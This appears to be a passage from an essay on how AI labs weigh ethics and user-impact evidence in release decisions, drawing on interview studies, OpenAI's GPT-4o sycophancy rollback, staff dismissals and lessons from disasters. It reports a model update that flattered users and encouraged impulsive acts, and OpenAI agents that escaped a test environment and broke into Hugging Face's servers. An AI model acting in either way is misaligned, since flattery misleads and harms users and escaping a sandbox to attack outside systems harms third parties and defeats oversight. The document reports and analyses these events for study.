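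Many participants saw ethics as a chore, part of the "paperwork" they had to complete before releasing a system. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues then gave her the job every time.

Other participants tried to raise the status of ethics work by making it more like engineering. One engineer complained that filling in a model card was "subjective", because a colleague might answer the same questions differently. The engineer's team was building tools to calculate the answers instead. That would make the cards more consistent but also hide disagreements that the team might have needed to discuss.

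Widder found that automated and quantified work of this kind gained some legitimacy, while complaints based on lived experience often did not. The main example is a woman of colour who worked on virtual reality software that gave every user white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that people with one hand could use. Her team told her that "nobody asked for it" and made the hands grey.

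This example only partly supports Widder's argument. The woman had first cited research on the commercial benefits of diversity, and that failed too. Her colleagues may have cared less about the kind of evidence she had than about whether a paying customer had made the request. Another team in the study was developing a body-scanning app and tested it on its own members. The team realised that a scan could worsen someone's body image, and added a tutorial to prepare users for what they would see. Here personal experience did shape the product, perhaps because it fitted the team's wish to please customers.

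Widder recruited some participants through personal referrals and does not report how common each experience was. The study also covers technologists in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety teams at frontier labs.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) put a similar question to specialists in AI safety and ethics. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a 2026 conference. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued studies of people more than they conducted them. Technical researchers rated such studies as less useful than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated less often across disciplines.

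When asked what prevented them from studying people, respondents rated practical problems highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while doubts about the usefulness of such studies averaged 1.2. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and abandoned a planned $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI.

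Some of the reluctance to run studies with human participants was about status. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided them because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". Interviewees also objected, reasonably, that existing experiments were badly designed, and one pointed out that companies update their models too often to test each version on people. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include participants superficially to make a study look valid.

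Their sample provides little direct evidence about labs, since about 71 percent of respondents worked in academia and only one interviewee worked in industry. Respondents could also call a method useful without having to pay for it. Still, if money is one of the main obstacles, large AI companies can overcome it more easily than most universities.

Experiments with people have gained prestige since Widder's interviews. Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said many researchers prefer uplift trials, such as the one in the biology laboratory. These trials produce the averages that engineers are used to, so their popularity does not mean interpretive work has gained the same standing.

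### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong. During part of its training, a model learns to produce responses that score well on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Leveson warned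 about this kind of failure.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared material, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. None of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

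Experienced model designers at OpenAI also spent time talking to each new model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Some said the updated model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which their testing did not explicitly cover. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. The company released it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

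The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, which were interpretive judgements by OpenAI's own staff. That is fair, but the A/B test was also evidence about people using the system, so the problem was not only that benchmarks had outweighed evidence from the human interaction layer. OpenAI had observed users and drawn the wrong conclusion, because a person may enjoy a conversation that is bad for them.

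Hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, without which readers cannot judge how much weight such impressions deserve. It also does not report how many users took part in the A/B test or who made the final decision.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before deployment, consider an extra testing phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. The promise to act on qualitative evidence was a real concession on method, but it left the decision with OpenAI. The company made the promise within days of the failure, before anyone could see whether it would keep it. By September 2026, its system card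 for GPT-6 Astra included mental health tests, but they used simulated users.

### Looking for a similar case at Google

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows that evidence from use can change a company's decision after launch. Google likewise suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after users posted historically inaccurate results, including pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War as people of several races. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

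Google had tried to correct a representation harm in which image generators show a narrow range of people, and had caused another kind of error. Whether the correction was appropriate depended on the setting, much as the 2023 framework would predict. But Google acted in response to a public outcry, so the case does not show that a planned evaluation of effects on users or society had any power over the release.

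Cases in which such an evaluation held back a Google model before launch are harder to find. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because a company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something harmful. A delayed launch may leave no public trace, whereas a bad launch can be on the news the same day. Published cases therefore probably make labs look more careless than they are. They may also make labs look more candid, since companies choose which mistakes to explain in detail.

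### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal some of what companies leave out, but they depend on those companies for their jobs. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

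*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

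The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In a post on X that Forlini quotes, Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

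Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang wrote on X that OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account, she later accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

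These accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a rule about information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, if either did. Wang's account of the email has no obvious connection with outside evaluators, so it would be a mistake to treat all three dismissals as one decision about METR.

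METR had already published its findings on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent that report. They still show that this kind of outside scrutiny can be fragile, because METR relied on a contact whom OpenAI could dismiss. If the letter is right, that contact was also working under unfinished rules. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now hesitate to share information with evaluators.

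Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to honour the September commitment by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

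Google faced a similar dispute in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, left while trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Widder describes her departure as a firing, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. In both disputes, the company controlled the jobs of people whose work could embarrass it.

### What it takes for a warning to work

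In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters in longer-established industries, such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle explosion. The four authors, one of whom works at Google Research, argue that people often knew about the danger beforehand, and they identify six recurring problems. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and blame the people who operate it.

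An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could damage the bank's bond portfolio. The risk department then changed core assumptions in its model, and the bank did not reduce its risk enough. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off a run that destroyed the bank.

Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning some people to question safety claims, but warn that appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments, assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effect when others saw the dissent as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. A few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold before the Challenger launch but could not stop the launch.

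They also argue that an organisation should agree in advance that certain concerns are decisive, so that it does not reopen the argument each time. By this standard, OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence was a sensible response to the GPT-4o failure. But the promise does not specify which concerns would be decisive, so a tester who finds the next model "slightly off" could face the same argument.

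A study of disasters cannot show how often these problems lead to disaster, because it leaves out rushed projects that ended well. Kroll and colleagues also support some of their claims about AI, such as the claim that safety review lacks veto power, with only a brief entry in a table. OpenAI did have safety evaluations that could block the GPT-4o update, but they tested for other dangers.

### Evaluation as an argument about regulation

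A company's authority over its releases also depends on the law, and companies can use evaluations to influence what the law requires. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help companies avoid existing rules and those that help them shape future ones. They put safety evaluations in the second group, but explicitly say they are not arguing that such tools fail to protect people.

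They describe a circular argument. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, such as adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, but describe the science of evaluation as too young to support detailed laws. That becomes a reason to fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

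The two halves of this argument can both be true. A test may be good enough to make a company take precautions but still change too quickly for lawmakers to write into a statute. Regulators also need ways to measure danger, so better evaluations could make binding laws easier to enforce. De and colleagues also found that companies have supported some enforceable rules.

Yew and Judge show that evaluations help companies in arguments over regulation, but not that lawmakers would have passed stronger laws without the evaluations. Their argument may apply even more to the outer layers, where methods are less developed than in capability testing. By sincerely calling for more research on AI's social effects, a lab could gain several years without binding rules. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a deadline for the research, or by requiring companies to report incidents while it continues.

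### The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project

Biologists had already tried funding research on the social consequences of their work. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, and its two main American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, set aside 3 to 5 percent of their annual genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications. James Watson, who first led the project at the National Institutes of Health, had announced in 1988 that some of the money should go to such research.

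The programme funded studies of privacy, genetic testing and discrimination by insurers and employers. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which restricted the use of genetic information in health insurance and employment. The programme helped to build the case for such protections, but patients' groups and scientists also campaigned for them.

Critics argued that the project had co-opted ethicists by paying them, because scholars who depended on its grants might study how to manage its effects and be slower to ask whether it should go ahead or who would profit. Defenders replied that expert review of grant applications protected the scholars' independence, and that nobody else was likely to pay for so much of this research. Selznick's definition partly supports both sides. The project brought possible critics into its organisation and left its leaders in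 charge of the sequencing, but some of the research also contributed to a debate that produced legal protections.

The funders were public agencies that answered to Congress, and much of the money went to university researchers whom the agencies did not employ. An AI company studying its own social effects has neither safeguard unless it creates one. It could copy the genome project by giving outside researchers a fixed share of its budget. It would still have to decide whether their findings could delay a model's release, since the genome programme's researchers never had the power to delay the sequencing.
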